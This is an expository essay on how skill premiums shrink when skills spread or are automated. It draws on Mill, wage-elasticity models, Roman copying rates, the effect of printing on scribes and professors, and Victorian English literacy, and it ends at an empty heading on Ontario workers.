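# When Scarce Skills Become Common: Historical Cases and What They Imply for Work under Advanced AI

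## How a skill earns extra pay and how it loses it

A skill premium is how much more people with a particular skill earn than otherwise similar people without it, usually given as a ratio or percentage. Reading, shorthand, bookkeeping and computer programming have each at some time paid well above ordinary labour. A premium can shrink because many more people learn the skill or because a machine takes over the work. Economists have written about these changes since the eighteenth century, and interest has grown since 2022, when AI systems that write prose and code came into wide use.

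In the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill described in *The Principles of Political Economy* how literacy was losing its extra pay. Until recently, Mill wrote, every job that required reading and writing had recruited from a small class, because most people had never had the chance to learn, and these jobs were "immensely overpaid" compared with ordinary work. When schooling reached many more people, pay for the lower grades of educated work fell greatly. Mill called the earlier pay a monopoly price, although no guild or law kept it high. The cost of schooling, and of feeding the pupil in the meantime, was enough to keep most labouring families out.

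### Pay at the margin

Literacy did not become less useful as it spread. Adam Smith had noticed the same puzzle in the prices of goods. *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond "Paradox"*, published by AdamSmithWorks, reprints the passage from *The Wealth of Nations* in which he writes that "Nothing is more useful than water: but it will purchase scarce any thing," whereas a diamond has hardly any use and trades for a great deal. Econlib, an online economics library, explains that Smith had failed to separate total utility, the benefit people get from all the water they use, from marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit. Price follows marginal utility because a buyer deciding about one more litre compares the price only with what that litre adds.

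The same reasoning applies to work. Suppose ten people in a town can write letters, and together they write 100 a week. They write the 100 letters that matter most to the townspeople, the least important of which is worth $20 to its sender. The price settles near $20 even for a petition that will save somebody's farm, because a writer who charged $200 for it would lose the job to another writer. Now suppose 100 people in the town can write. They can write 1,000 letters a week, the least important of which is worth $1 to its sender. The price drops to about $1, and each writer's weekly income drops from about $200 to about $10, even though the town benefits more from writing than before, because it still gets the original 100 letters and now gets 900 more.

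The fall need not be so steep. Mill thought that if there were ten times as many competent watchmakers and makers of optical instruments, people would still buy everything they made, but at lower prices. How far prices fall depends on how quickly the value of extra work declines.

### The supply and demand formula

Labour economists usually express this with one equation, which goes back to work by Jan Tinbergen in the 1970s:

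ln(skilled wage / unskilled wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(skilled workers / unskilled workers)]

The left side is the natural logarithm of the wage ratio; logarithms turn percentage changes into additions. The last term contains the relative supply, the number of workers who have the skill divided by the number who do not. D is relative demand, how strongly employers favour skilled workers, in the same logarithmic units as supply. Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap skilled for unskilled workers when their relative pay changes. If they swap readily, σ is high and a change in supply has little effect on the premium.

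Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, derive the equation from two assumptions. The first is that output Q depends on skilled labour S and unskilled labour U in this way:

Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b measure how productive technology makes each kind of worker, α is the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers, and ρ governs how well one kind stands in for the other, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The second assumption is that employers pay each worker what one more worker of that kind adds to output. Dividing the skilled worker's addition by the unskilled worker's gives the wage ratio, and taking logarithms gives the equation above, with

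D = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) ln(a/b)

So demand for a skill rises when more of the economy's work shifts to the people who have it. If σ is above 1, demand also rises when technology makes those people more productive relative to everyone else.

Autor, Goldin and Katz estimated that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between American college and high-school graduates was about 1.62 from 1914 to 2017. At that value, a 10% rise in the relative supply of college graduates typically cut their wage premium by around 6%. Goldin and Katz had earlier estimated σ at 1.64 in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2007).

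Suppose σ = 1.6 and skilled workers earn $40 an hour while unskilled workers earn $20, so the wage ratio is 2. If relative supply rises by 50% and demand doesn't change, the logarithm of the wage ratio falls by ln(1.5)/1.6 = 0.405/1.6 = 0.253. This multiplies the ratio by 0.776, a fall of about 22%, to 1.55. The same change looks much larger when expressed as a percentage premium, which falls from 100% to 55%. To hold the ratio at 2, D would have to rise by 0.405, which means relative demand must also grow by 50%.

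The 22% may be too large. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, a statistical review of the published estimates, corrects for the tendency of striking results to be published more often, and finds a mean σ of 4 with a lower bound of 2. At σ = 2 the same rise in supply cuts the wage ratio by 18%, and at σ = 4 by just under 10%. The ratio falls in every case, but with a higher σ a skill could spread a good deal further before its holders noticed the effect on their pay.

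Pay also changes for reasons other than supply and technology. Goldin and Katz estimate that temporary forces, including wartime wage policy and strong industrial unions, held the American college premium in 1949 about 13% below the level that supply and demand would have produced. Mill thought a copying clerk would be overpaid even at the wage of a bricklayer's labourer, since copying was as easy to learn and less than a tenth as hard. He suspected that part of the clerk's pay came from custom, because clerks had long been expected to dress like better-paid people.

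### Learning, simplification and automation

A skill can become common because more people learn it, because a tool lets untrained people do the work, or because a machine does the work by itself. All three make the product plentiful, but they hurt and help different people.

Learning fits the formula best. Newcomers gain as long as the premium still covers the cost of their training, and buyers gain from lower prices. The remaining unskilled workers gain too, because fewer people now compete for unskilled jobs. The people already in the occupation lose, having paid for their training when they could expect to earn more from it. Mill thought their losses were limited because skilled pay has to cover the cost of learning in the long run, "since otherwise no one would learn the skilled employments." That limit no longer holds when a government teaches the skill to every child for its own reasons.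 Pay for using the skill can then fall to the level of ordinary labour, though hardly below it, because people with the skill can always take an ordinary job.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call the second case simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Their model treats an occupation as a set of tasks, each a single activity such as reconciling an account. Each task has skill requirements, and a worker's output depends on how well his or her skills match them. Simplification lowers the requirements, so people who could not do the task before gain most, and trained workers face new competitors who never trained.

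Althoff and Reichardt applied their model to AI, using large language models' estimates of how far AI could change each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall furthest, as one would expect when a job becomes easier to enter. Workers also learn less, because in the model people build skills by doing tasks that stretch them. These are simulations, and the rise in average pay depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It shrinks from 28% to 0.3% once the model includes a cost of adopting AI that is highest for lower-skill workers, although the wage ratio still falls by 15%.

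Automation means that a machine takes over a task that workers used to do. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, firms hand a task to a machine when

w/(γf) > R/φ

where w is the worker's wage, γf is what the worker produces in a given time, R is the cost of the machine and φ is what the machine produces. The left side is the cost of one unit of work by hand and the right side the cost of one unit by machine. Competition among machine owners then pulls the price of the work down towards R/φ, and a person who carries on by hand can earn no more than γf × R/φ.

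Only automation can push the price of work below what a person can live on. Suppose a copyist produces ten pages an hour and needs $8 an hour to live. However many people learn to copy, the price cannot stay under 80 cents a page for long, because each page still takes six minutes and people who cannot live on the work leave it. A tool that lets anyone produce 40 pages an hour can bring the price down to 20 cents a page, but an hour's work still brings in $8. If a machine can copy a page for one cent and the price falls to match, someone copying by hand earns 10 cents an hour, and someone using the tool earns 40 cents. The machine's cost does not depend on what people need to live on, so the price can keep falling after they can no longer make a living from the work.

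There are marginal exceptions. People with other income can work for less than a living, and Mill noted that occupations with a few great prizes attract so many hopefuls that their average reward can fall to zero or below. In those cases somebody else's money supports the worker. People also don't always leave promptly. When power looms were taking over hand-loom weaving, Mill quoted a contemporary who believed that a weaver would "stand by his loom while it will enable him to exist, however miserably," because he liked setting his own hours.

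Automation also benefits buyers, who pay less, and machine owners, who collect the returns. Workers for whom the automated task was only part of the job can spend more time on the rest, and may earn more, depending on whether the machine took over the difficult part or the routine part. Workers fare worst when their occupation consisted mainly of the automated task and they can't get other work that pays as well.

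### Relative pay, absolute pay and the baseline skill

The formula gives the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages, which can fall even when both wages rise. In the worked example, skilled workers started at $40 and unskilled workers at $20, and the ratio fell from 2 to 1.55. If the unskilled wage stayed at $20, skilled workers now earn $31 and have lost nearly a quarter of their income. If general growth has meanwhile doubled the unskilled wage to $40, skilled workers earn $62 and have gained more than half. Mill wanted the gap corrected "by raising the unskilled, not by lowering the skilled," and much of the American narrowing between about 1920 and the early 1950s happened that way. Goldin and Katz describe earnings in skilled occupations as rising, but more slowly than earnings in less skilled ones.

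The same distinction applies to workers as a whole. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI raises real wages but reduces labour's share of national income. This holds when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (a different σ from the one between skilled and unskilled workers) is between 1 and about 3. Above about 3, AI replaces workers so easily that real wages fall.

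Early evidence on generative AI calls for the same care. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, report that moving from a job with low exposure to one with high exposure goes with a 4.9% wage decline, with no detectable change in employment. Because that figure compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, it does not by itself show whether people in the exposed jobs earned less than before or only missed raises that others got. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that after two years generative AI had changed what people did at work but had no visible effect yet on their pay.

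A skill that has spread to almost everyone becomes a baseline skill, which earns nothing extra but shuts people who lack it out of most jobs. Mill described people who, for want of skill and education, "are rejected from all other employments" and do the most repulsive work for the lowest pay. Wage surveys can easily miss how much the skill matters to the few who lack it, because people without a job have no wage to record. The American high-school diploma moved partway toward this baseline status. Goldin and Katz find that employers treated graduates and dropouts as much closer substitutes after 1950 than before, with the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two groups rising from about 2 to about 5.

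### Computers, pencils and the trouble with measurement

All of this assumes that we can measure a skill premium, which requires comparing people who have a skill with people who lack it but are alike in every other way. The best-known dispute over such a measurement concerns office computers. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, concluded that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar people who did not.

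Krueger (1991), the working paper behind that article, reports that computer users in a large government survey earned 31.8% more than other workers in 1984 and 38.4% more in 1989. Much of that gap reflected differences in education, experience, sex, union membership and similar traits. Adjusting for these reduced it to 18.5% in 1984 and 20.6% in 1989, and also adjusting for detailed occupation and industry reduced the 1989 gap to 11.4%.

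Over the same five years, the share of workers using a computer rose from 24.6% to 37.4%. Their relative supply therefore rose by 83%, yet the premium did not fall. With constant demand and σ = 4, the formula predicts a 14% drop in the wage ratio, which would erase nearly all of the 1984 premium. With σ = 1.6, the predicted drop is close to a third. Krueger argued that demand for people with computer skills had grown at least as fast as their number, which was plausible because the quality-adjusted price of small computers was falling by 28% a year. Alternatively, the 18.5% premium may never have been a return to computer skills.

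Krueger knew of that danger and tried several checks. If computer users earned more because they were abler people, those who used a computer only at home should have earned a similar premium. They earned about 7% more than non-users, while those who used one only at work earned nearly 18% more. Krueger also telephoned temporary-employment agencies in four cities. They typically quoted $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them. About 62% of the agencies trained their secretaries in advance, almost always at the agency's own expense, which Krueger took as a sign that the skill was valuable. But it could equally suggest that the skill was cheap to teach, in which case scarcity would not easily explain a 40% premium. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, similarly objects that, judged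 by the wage gain from a year of schooling, Krueger's premium implied that learning to use an office computer took the equivalent of two years at school.

The most damaging reply, DiNardo and Pischke's (1997) *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, used three large German surveys that asked people which tools they used at work. It found a computer premium very similar to the American one, but it also found large premiums for using a calculator, a telephone, and a pen or pencil, and another for working while sitting down. Using a pencil is a baseline skill that nearly every worker has, so it should earn no premium. More likely, pencils, telephones and chairs are common in desk jobs, desk jobs go to people whom employers would pay well anyway, and the usual statistical adjustments miss much of what sets those people apart. If so, some unknown part of the computer premium has the same source.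 Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, remarks that research on the wage effect of computer use nearly stopped after this result.

The pencil result does not rule out that computers raised D, the demand for educated workers in general, even if knowing how to operate one earned an individual little. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger argued that they did. According to the NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a summary of their work, computers may account for 30 to 50% of the extra growth in demand for more-skilled workers since 1970. A survey question about who uses a keyboard cannot separate a secretary's pay rise for learning word processing from a graduate's pay rise because firms reorganised around computers.

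Newer studies try to avoid the problem by comparing jobs instead of people. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, compared American job advertisements within the same occupation, industry, firm and county, and found that those listing at least one newly emerging skill offered 2 to 4% higher pay. This is much smaller than Krueger's estimate, and may still be partly a pencil premium, since a firm that lists a new skill may also be seeking a better applicant.

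## Copying books by hand, before and after the printing press

In late 301 the Roman emperor Diocletian and his three co-rulers tried to curb inflation by setting maximum prices for more than 1,200 goods and services, including copying. *An English translation of the Edict on Maximum Prices* (Kropff, 2016) lists the rates in denarii, by then a unit of account rather than a coin in daily use. A scribe could charge up to 25 denarii for 100 lines of the best writing and 20 for the second quality, and a notary could charge up to 10 for 100 lines of a petition or legal document. The maximum daily wage, on top of food, was 25 denarii for a farm labourer, shepherd or sewer cleaner, 50 for a carpenter or baker, and 150 for a painter of figures.

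A line in this sense was a fixed quantity of text, in theory 16 syllables, as Nongbri explains in *Stichometry 2*. A hundred lines therefore came to 1,600 syllables, or about 650 Latin words. People paid by the count, which was not always reliable. The compiler of one ancient book list blamed greed for the incomplete counts in circulation and recounted every book himself.

A copyist's daily earnings depended on speed, which we can only guess. At 30 lines an hour for eight hours, a copyist would have written 240 lines a day and earned 60 denarii at the best rate or 48 at the second. For comparison, the labourer's and carpenter's wages need to include the value of their food. At the edict's prices, a litre of wheat, half a pound of beef and half a pint of ordinary wine cost about 14 denarii, which brings the labourer's daily pay to 39 denarii and the carpenter's to 64. On these assumptions,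 a copyist paid the best rate earned about 50% more than a labourer and slightly less than a carpenter. At half the speed, the copyist would have earned less than the labourer. A notary had to write 390 lines a day to match the labourer, though a quick hand and standard phrases would have helped.

All of these rates are legal maximums, not records of wages paid. In the preface, the emperors explain that they are setting limits rather than fixed prices because many provinces already had low prices, and they threaten anyone who charges more with death. Lactantius, a writer hostile to Diocletian, claimed that the edict caused bloodshed and wrecked trade until it was withdrawn, but Kropff hesitates to trust his account. Actual pay could therefore have been lower than the maximum, or higher where people ignored the law. The ratios between the rates are probably more useful than the rates themselves,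 since officials presumably started from what each kind of work usually paid.

The ceilings on teaching fees help show how copying compared with other literate occupations. A teacher could charge each pupil up to 50 denarii a month for elementary letters, 75 for arithmetic or shorthand, 200 for literature or geometry and 250 for rhetoric. A labourer who worked 25 days a month received 625 denarii plus food. To take in the same amount of money, a teacher of letters needed 13 pupils, a teacher of arithmetic nine and a teacher of rhetoric three. Longer lessons or smaller classes may explain part of the difference in fees. An advocate could charge 1,000 denarii for pleading a single case, as much as a copyist doing the best-quality work would earn in nearly 17 days at the assumed speed. Copyists earned about as much as craftsmen, while the large fees went to people who could compose an argument.

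### The price of a book

By the late Middle Ages copying was a commercial trade. From the twelfth century onwards, according to Ramsmussen's *The transition from manuscript to printed book*, the public wanted more prayer books, saints' lives and romances in its own languages than monastic scribes could supply. Workshops took up the extra work and divided it into stages. Writing still accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of a book, according to Dittmar's *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (2019). Scribes could speed up only by writing less legibly, and some drew up price lists for the different styles of handwriting they offered, much as Diocletian's officials had done.

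Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. To measure what followed, Dittmar collected more than 1,600 prices of printed books between 1460 and 1625. Over 800 come from Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus, who bought books of every kind in 41 cities and noted what each one cost and the exchange rate that day. Dittmar converted the prices into days of a labourer's wages and fitted an equation to 1,474 of them:

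ln(price per page) = α × year + β × characteristics + error

Here α is the yearly trend. The characteristics include the book's format, illustrations, coloured ink, material (parchment or paper), and subject, sorted into 37 categories. Dittmar estimates that prices fell by 2.4% a year without controlling for these characteristics and by 1.7% a year after controlling for them. Roughly a third of the decline therefore came from changes in the kinds of books on sale, and the rest from similar books getting cheaper. Over a century, 2.4% a year cuts a price by 91%, and 1.7% a year cuts it by 82%.

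Dittmar also reports that 200 pages cost close to 100 days' wages in the 1460s and less than one day's wages by 1600. That drop is steeper than his trend, which would bring 100 days down only to three or four. The trend is probably safer to use because it draws on all the observations.

The surviving book prices from before the printing press are too few to support strong conclusions. The economic historian Gregory Clark found only 32 English prices from before 1450, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*. These prices seem to drop around 1350, a century before Gutenberg, perhaps because cheaper paper was replacing parchment.

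The press lowered book prices gradually, partly because many towns had only one printer. In an article for the LSE, Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25% when another printing firm entered the market.

Suppose a 200-page manuscript sells for 100 days of a labourer's pay, and two-thirds of that, or 67 days' pay, goes to the copyist. A copyist who writes five pages a day finishes in 40 days and earns about 1.7 times a labourer's wage, close to what a skilled craftsman in Florence earned. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. To match the new price, the copyist would have to sell the book for 33 days' pay. Materials and other costs had previously come to that much, so the copyist would earn nothing for 40 days of writing, or a little if paper were cheaper. As in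 the earlier example of the one-cent page, the cost of machine production now set the price.

### Professors' pay

While the price of copied text fell sharply, professors began to earn more. Dittmar's evidence is 8,357 yearly salary records from seven Italian universities (Bologna, Florence, Padua, Pavia, Perugia, Pisa and Rome) between 1400 and 1599. Salaries are easier to compare at these universities because they paid in money, kept records from before and after printing, and generally barred professors from earning more by teaching elsewhere. At Oxford, by contrast, a salary could be a mix of cash, privileges and rights.

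Dittmar divided each salary by what a skilled building craftsman would have earned in 250 days of work that year. The table gives the results for each quarter-century. Printing reached Rome in the late 1460s and the other cities in the 1470s.

| Quarter-century starting | Median professor | Mean professor | School teachers (mean) | Bank clerks (mean) | Unskilled labourers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
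| 1400 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 1425 | 0.98 | 1.87 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| 1450 | 0.94 | 1.93 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1475 | 1.36 | 2.87 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1500 | 1.74 | 3.46 | 1.94 | – | 0.56 |
| 1525 | 2.07 | 3.66 | – | – | 0.56 |
| 1550 | 1.76 | 3.21 | – | – | 0.54 |
| 1575 | 2.29 | 3.42 | – | 0.96 | 0.47 |

For 75 years the median professor earned about as much as a mason. A century after printing arrived, the median professor earned roughly twice as much as a mason. The 25th-percentile professor's salary also rose, from about half a craftsman's pay to somewhat more than a craftsman's pay.

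Bank clerks are a useful comparison because they could read, write and do arithmetic, and their relative pay was the same at the end of the period as at the start. The figures come from only 137 salaries, with a 75-year gap in the middle, but they show no sign that printing raised the value of literacy in general. The gains went to people with a university education and something to teach. None of these ratios is strictly a skill premium, because nobody can adjust for the other differences between a professor and a clerk or a mason.

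Science professors' pay rose most. Dittmar counts anatomy, astronomy, botany, mathematics, medicine and natural philosophy as science, and law, theology, rhetoric, poetry and classical languages as non-science. The mean science salary rose from 2.07 times a craftsman's pay before 1475 to 3.90 times afterwards, while the non-science mean rose from 1.76 to 2.91 times. He also compares professors at the same university in the same quarter-century, allowing for the higher pay of the law and medical faculties. In most periods after 1475, the science professors' advantage was 22 to 32% larger than just before 1475. The estimate for 1525 to 1549 is similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

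Science's share of university courses had been declining before printing but rose from the late 1400s. Since pay rose as well, demand must have grown faster than supply, and Dittmar looks for what increased employers' demand.

Cheap printed books gave scholars more theories and observations to compare, and made their names known far beyond their own lecture halls. Authors earned little from the books themselves, because other printers copied anything that sold. A Venetian complaint from 1496 describes rivals stealing proof sheets from a printer's workmen and flooding the market before the real edition was ready. But a well-known author could earn money from an employer. Universities wanted celebrated teachers because students followed them from town to town, and rulers wanted experts on irrigation, artillery and fortification. Galileo rushed his telescope discoveries into print in 1610 because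 he feared someone else would publish first, and he left his chair at Padua to become court mathematician to the Medici in Florence.

If this is right, a professor's pay should rise after he publishes. Dittmar followed the same professors over time and found that each additional scientific or mathematical publication was associated with a near doubling of salary at Italian universities (0.67 log points) and a rise of about 25% at three German-speaking ones (0.22 log points). He advises caution in treating these rises as effects of publishing. Names in the Italian records are often ambiguous, which makes it hard to match salaries to books. Most professors never published, and their pay rose too, so personal fame cannot be the whole explanation.

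Europe was changing in other ways in the late fifteenth century, and Dittmar relies mainly on timing to rule out rival causes. Professors' median pay was flat before printing, and scientists had not been gaining on their colleagues. The rise began in the 1470s, before Columbus reached the Americas in 1492 and the Reformation began in 1517, and it happened in cities that stayed Catholic. Greek scholars had started moving to Italy before Constantinople fell in 1453, and most of them were not scientists. The most serious rival is humanism, the revival of classical learning, which was already reshaping Italian education. But pay for teachers of rhetoric, poetry and classical languages was climbing before printing and lost ground afterwards. If the humanist trend had simply continued, it would have favoured those subjects rather than the sciences.

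Among 21,586 graduates of 17 German universities, the share who went into scientific careers began to rise after printing began and before the Reformation. However, historians know the later careers of only about a third of these graduates, and printing may have helped preserve the names of scientists in particular.

The study's main weakness is that it cannot compare cities that had presses with similar cities that did not, because every Italian university city in the data got one within a few years of the others. Anything else that raised professors' pay across northern Italy in the 1470s would look the same in Dittmar's figures. The wars of the 1500s, which made rulers value mathematicians who understood artillery, may also explain part of the later gains. Dittmar labelled the paper "Version 0.1 – Preliminary" in July 2019, and the number of salaries differs between the main graph (8,357),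 the description of the data (7,775) and the regressions (7,015). The doubling is large enough that these differences are unlikely to remove it, but how much of it the press caused is less certain.

### What happened to the copyists

Copyists were busier than ever for the first twenty years of printing. Paul Needham, a historian of early printing, counted manuscripts that scribes had dated, and History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* reproduces his figures. The count rose from 688 in 1446–1450 to 1,035 in 1466–1470. Over the next four five-year periods it fell to 800, 531, 389 and then 309 in 1486–1490, a drop of 70% in two decades.

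Printing began to replace hand copying when it spread, rather than as soon as Gutenberg invented it. Needham estimates that European printers produced some 325 to 350 surviving editions up to 1469. They produced more than 400 in 1470 and 1471 and nearly 800 in the next two years. Customers seem to have switched easily. Bühler, in *The Fifteenth Century Book*, writes that people of the time regarded printed books as ordinary books made by "a new method of artificial writing." AI Impacts reports that Europeans produced very few books by hand after 1500.

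Dated manuscripts are only a rough guide to lost jobs. Scribes dated a minority of their work, and many who did were not copying for a living. About 250 handwritten copies of one Latin–German dictionary survive from the fifteenth century, and in many of them the writers noted that they were students copying for their own use. A student who bought a printed dictionary instead lost no income and saved weeks of work. Part of the 70% fall is therefore a fall in unpaid copying. Dittmar's data include no comparable series for professional copyists' earnings, so the size of their loss has to be inferred from book prices.

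Some copyists moved into printing. Peter Schöffer studied at Erfurt, worked as a calligrapher in Paris in 1449, and then joined Gutenberg and the financier Johann Fust in the first printing workshop in Mainz. There he worked mainly on making print look like good handwriting. His experience with letters and page layout was very valuable to the business, but he also had a university education and a partner with money. Printers had to spend a lot of money before they sold the first copy, so an ordinary copyist could more easily work for a printer than start a printing business.

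Printing also created other work done by hand. Early printers often left coloured initials and headings for someone to add with a pen, and a few surviving copies carry notes of what this cost. Dittmar lists illuminators, translators and paper makers among the people printing towns attracted. Illuminating used some of a scribe's skills, but there are no figures for how many scribes became illuminators or what they earned.

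Copying survived where people wanted only a few copies, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a copyist writes eight pages a day, so each page takes an eighth of a day. A printer needs a full day to set one page in type and can then print 500 copies of that page in another day. Printing n copies costs this much labour per copy:

1/n + 1/500 days

For a single copy, printing takes just over a day a page, eight times as long as writing it out. The two methods take about the same time per copy when eight copies are made. At 200 copies, the size of Gutenberg's Bible edition, printing takes 0.007 days a page per copy, about one-eighteenth of the time needed to copy by hand. These speeds are invented, and the example leaves out the cost of type and presses, which would raise the number of copies needed to make printing worthwhile. But at any realistic speed, handwriting remained the better method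 for a will, a contract or a letter, because people needed only one or two copies.

Legal and office writing was therefore still done by hand, and in the mid-nineteenth century Mill could still use the copying clerk as an everyday example of an overpaid worker. It is harder to establish how well this work paid in the decades after Gutenberg. Under Diocletian it had been paid the lowest of the three copying rates, and copyists who lost book work and turned to documents would have pushed pay down further. The closest available evidence is the pay of Italian bank clerks, which stayed flat.

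A few rich people kept paying for beautiful handwriting. Antonio Sinibaldi, a Florentine born in 1443, signed 35 manuscripts, and Critelli, in *The Library of a 'Humanist Prince' Federico da Montefeltro and His Manuscripts*, dates 24 of them to between 1468 and 1499. He thus worked through the decades when book copying collapsed. His clients included Lorenzo de' Medici, a cardinal from the royal house of Aragon, and Matthias Corvinus, the king of Hungary. These buyers wanted an object that few others could own, so a cheap printed copy was no substitute. They could support Sinibaldi and some others like him, but there were too few of them to support the whole trade.

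Calligraphers reportedly complained when Fust and Schöffer began selling large numbers of identical, regular-looking books, but scribes do not seem to have rioted. Several things may explain this. Demand for handwritten books was still growing when the press appeared, so copyists had twenty years of good business before demand fell. Dittmar and Seabold point out in the LSE article that printing also fell outside guild regulation, so copyists had no obvious rule to invoke against it. Many of the people who copied books by hand were students and monks who did not depend on the income.

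### Did scribes become authors?

Most of the people who were copying books in 1470 did not become authors, although the history of printing is often told as if the press freed scribes to write books of their own.

Copying and composing had long been separate occupations. *Modes de production du livre au Moyen Age* describes writing in the monasteries as a chore that, until the thirteenth century, most intellectuals left to secretaries or regular copyists. They thought it took time away from study, their real work. A good copyist had a steady hand, patience and a knowledge of scripts, but those skills did not qualify anyone to write a treatise on astronomy. People who wrote one had usually spent years at a university. Copying a textbook may teach the copyist something, and a few scribes surely went on to write their own books, but Dittmar's records cannot show how many because they follow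 professors and graduates, not scribes.

Authorship was also a poor way to earn a living. Erasmus and Martin Luther sold enormous numbers of books, but piracy kept most authors from earning much from their books. Venice was one of the few cities where writers could live on sales, and those writers, known as *poligrafi*, appeared only in the later 1500s. That was at least 80 years after manuscript production peaked around 1470, too late for the copyists working then.

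## Reading and writing as schooling spread

Cheap printed books were useful only to people who could read, and in the mid-eighteenth century much of the English population could not. From 1754, a marriage law required nearly all couples to sign the parish register or, if they could not write, to make a mark, usually a cross. The historian Roger Schofield later took a random sample of 274 registers and counted the marks. In the 1750s about 60% of grooms and fewer than 40% of brides signed, and the men's rate hardly changed for the next fifty years. The men's rate then rose to 67.3% in 1841 and 80.6% in 1871, according to figures cited in *The Socioeconomic Return to Primary Schooling in Victorian England* (Long, 2006). By 1900 about 97% of both grooms and brides could sign.

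A signature is only a rough guide to what someone could read or write. Children usually learned to read before they learned to write, so some people who made a mark instead of signing could read. Graff, in *Literacy, Jobs, and Industrialization*, notes that signatures slightly underestimate reading for this reason. But a person could also learn to write only their name, so some of the people who signed the register probably could not have written a letter. Graff retells a story from a Canadian labour newspaper about a man in an English jail who had to sign his name to get bail and taught himself to do it overnight.

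The registers also reflect schooling from years earlier. Most people married in their twenties, so the grooms of 1871 had mostly been of school age in the 1850s. Parliament did not begin a national system of elementary schools until 1870, and attendance became compulsory throughout England only in 1880. The rise to 80% therefore happened while parents could still choose whether to send their children to school. Fees ran from one to eight pence a week, which was small compared with even a farm labourer's weekly wage of 9 to 15 shillings (a shilling was 12 pence). The larger cost was the two to four shillings a week that a child could have earned by working.

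About half of English children aged 6 to 14 were at school in 1851, and the average child stayed for around five years. One inspector expected pupils in the top class to read a page about an elephant or a crocodile "with tolerable fluency" and to do a sum in compound addition. In Cheshire, Shropshire and Staffordshire, only 20 to 30% of pupils reached that level.

Factories did little to encourage schooling at first. Graff draws on work by Schofield and Michael Sanderson, who found that literacy stagnated or fell in industrial districts in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Children there went to work instead of school, and many of the new factory workers could not read.

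The later growth in literacy should have put strong downward pressure on the pay of people who could write. In 1841, about two grooms could sign their names for each one who could not. That ratio rose to about four in 1871 and about 32 in 1900, a roughly 16-fold increase in relative supply. Even with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 4, the supply and demand formula predicts that this increase would halve the wage ratio if demand stayed constant. Literate workers who had earned 50% more than illiterate ones would end up earning 25% less. Since they could take ordinary jobs instead, the premium for being able to write would have fallen to zero well before 1900 and stopped there. Demand did grow, as railways, shops and government offices hired more people to keep records, so the premium may have lasted longer.

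### What going to school was worth

English marriage registers eventually recorded the occupations of the groom and his father, as well as the groom's signature or mark. Using these registers, the historian David Mitch found that grooms who signed had risen above their fathers' occupations more often than grooms who did not. According to Long, later work suggests that the effect may have been stronger in the countryside than in towns. These comparisons use the groom's job early in his working life and his father's job much later in life, so they miss any promotion the groom received after the wedding. Families who taught their sons to write may also have helped them in other ways.

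Long followed people over a longer period, matching 5,337 boys aged 6 to 13 in the 1851 census to their entries in the 1881 census by name, birth year and parish of birth. By 1881 they were in their mid-thirties to early forties, and Long sorted their occupations into five classes, from professional (class 1) to unskilled (class 5). The 1851 census listed children who attended school daily, so Long could compare men who had been at school that year with men who had not, adjusting for their fathers' class and other family circumstances.

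Going to school raised a boy's chance of a professional occupation by 0.7 percentage points, against a base of 1.8%, and his chance of a class 2 occupation, such as farmer or master carpenter, by 2.8 points. It lowered his chance of unskilled work by 2.9 points, or 29%. The census did not record wages, so Long assigned most men the average earnings for their occupation and the self-employed the average for their class. On this measure, boys who had been at school earned 7.7% more as adults. The gain was 10.7% for boys who were still at school between the ages of 10 and 13, who had probably learned more than simple reading.

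For most families this was worth the money. Long puts the cost of a year at school at £0.34 in fees and about £2.50 in lost wages. That year raised the pay of a man on average earnings of £81.50 by £6.28 a year for the rest of his working life. Even a family that valued money a year from now at 20% less than money today would come out ahead after he had worked for 11 years. But men in the two lowest classes earned only £35.70 on average, so their gain was £2.75 a year, which would not repay such an impatient family. Poor families had good reason to be impatient, since they needed the child's wages to live on. This is close to the barrier Mill described, and it was still there in 1851.

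A boy's adult class depended far more on his father's occupation than on his schooling. Having a father in skilled rather than unskilled work had more than two and a half times the effect of going to school, and having a professional father had almost nine times the effect. Long suggests that the schools may have been poor, or that English employers and families left little room for anyone to move up, since 40% of the men were in the same class as their fathers.

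The comparison probably understates the effect of schooling. A father's class reflects money, contacts and everything else a family could offer, while Long knows only whether a boy was at school when the census was taken. Some boys marked as absent had already had several years of lessons. Average earnings by occupation also hide any advantage a literate blacksmith had over an illiterate one. A gain of 7.7% is consistent with Mill's belief that competition had already removed most of the extra pay for educated work, but Long has no earlier estimate to compare it with.

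### Workers who could not sign in Ontario

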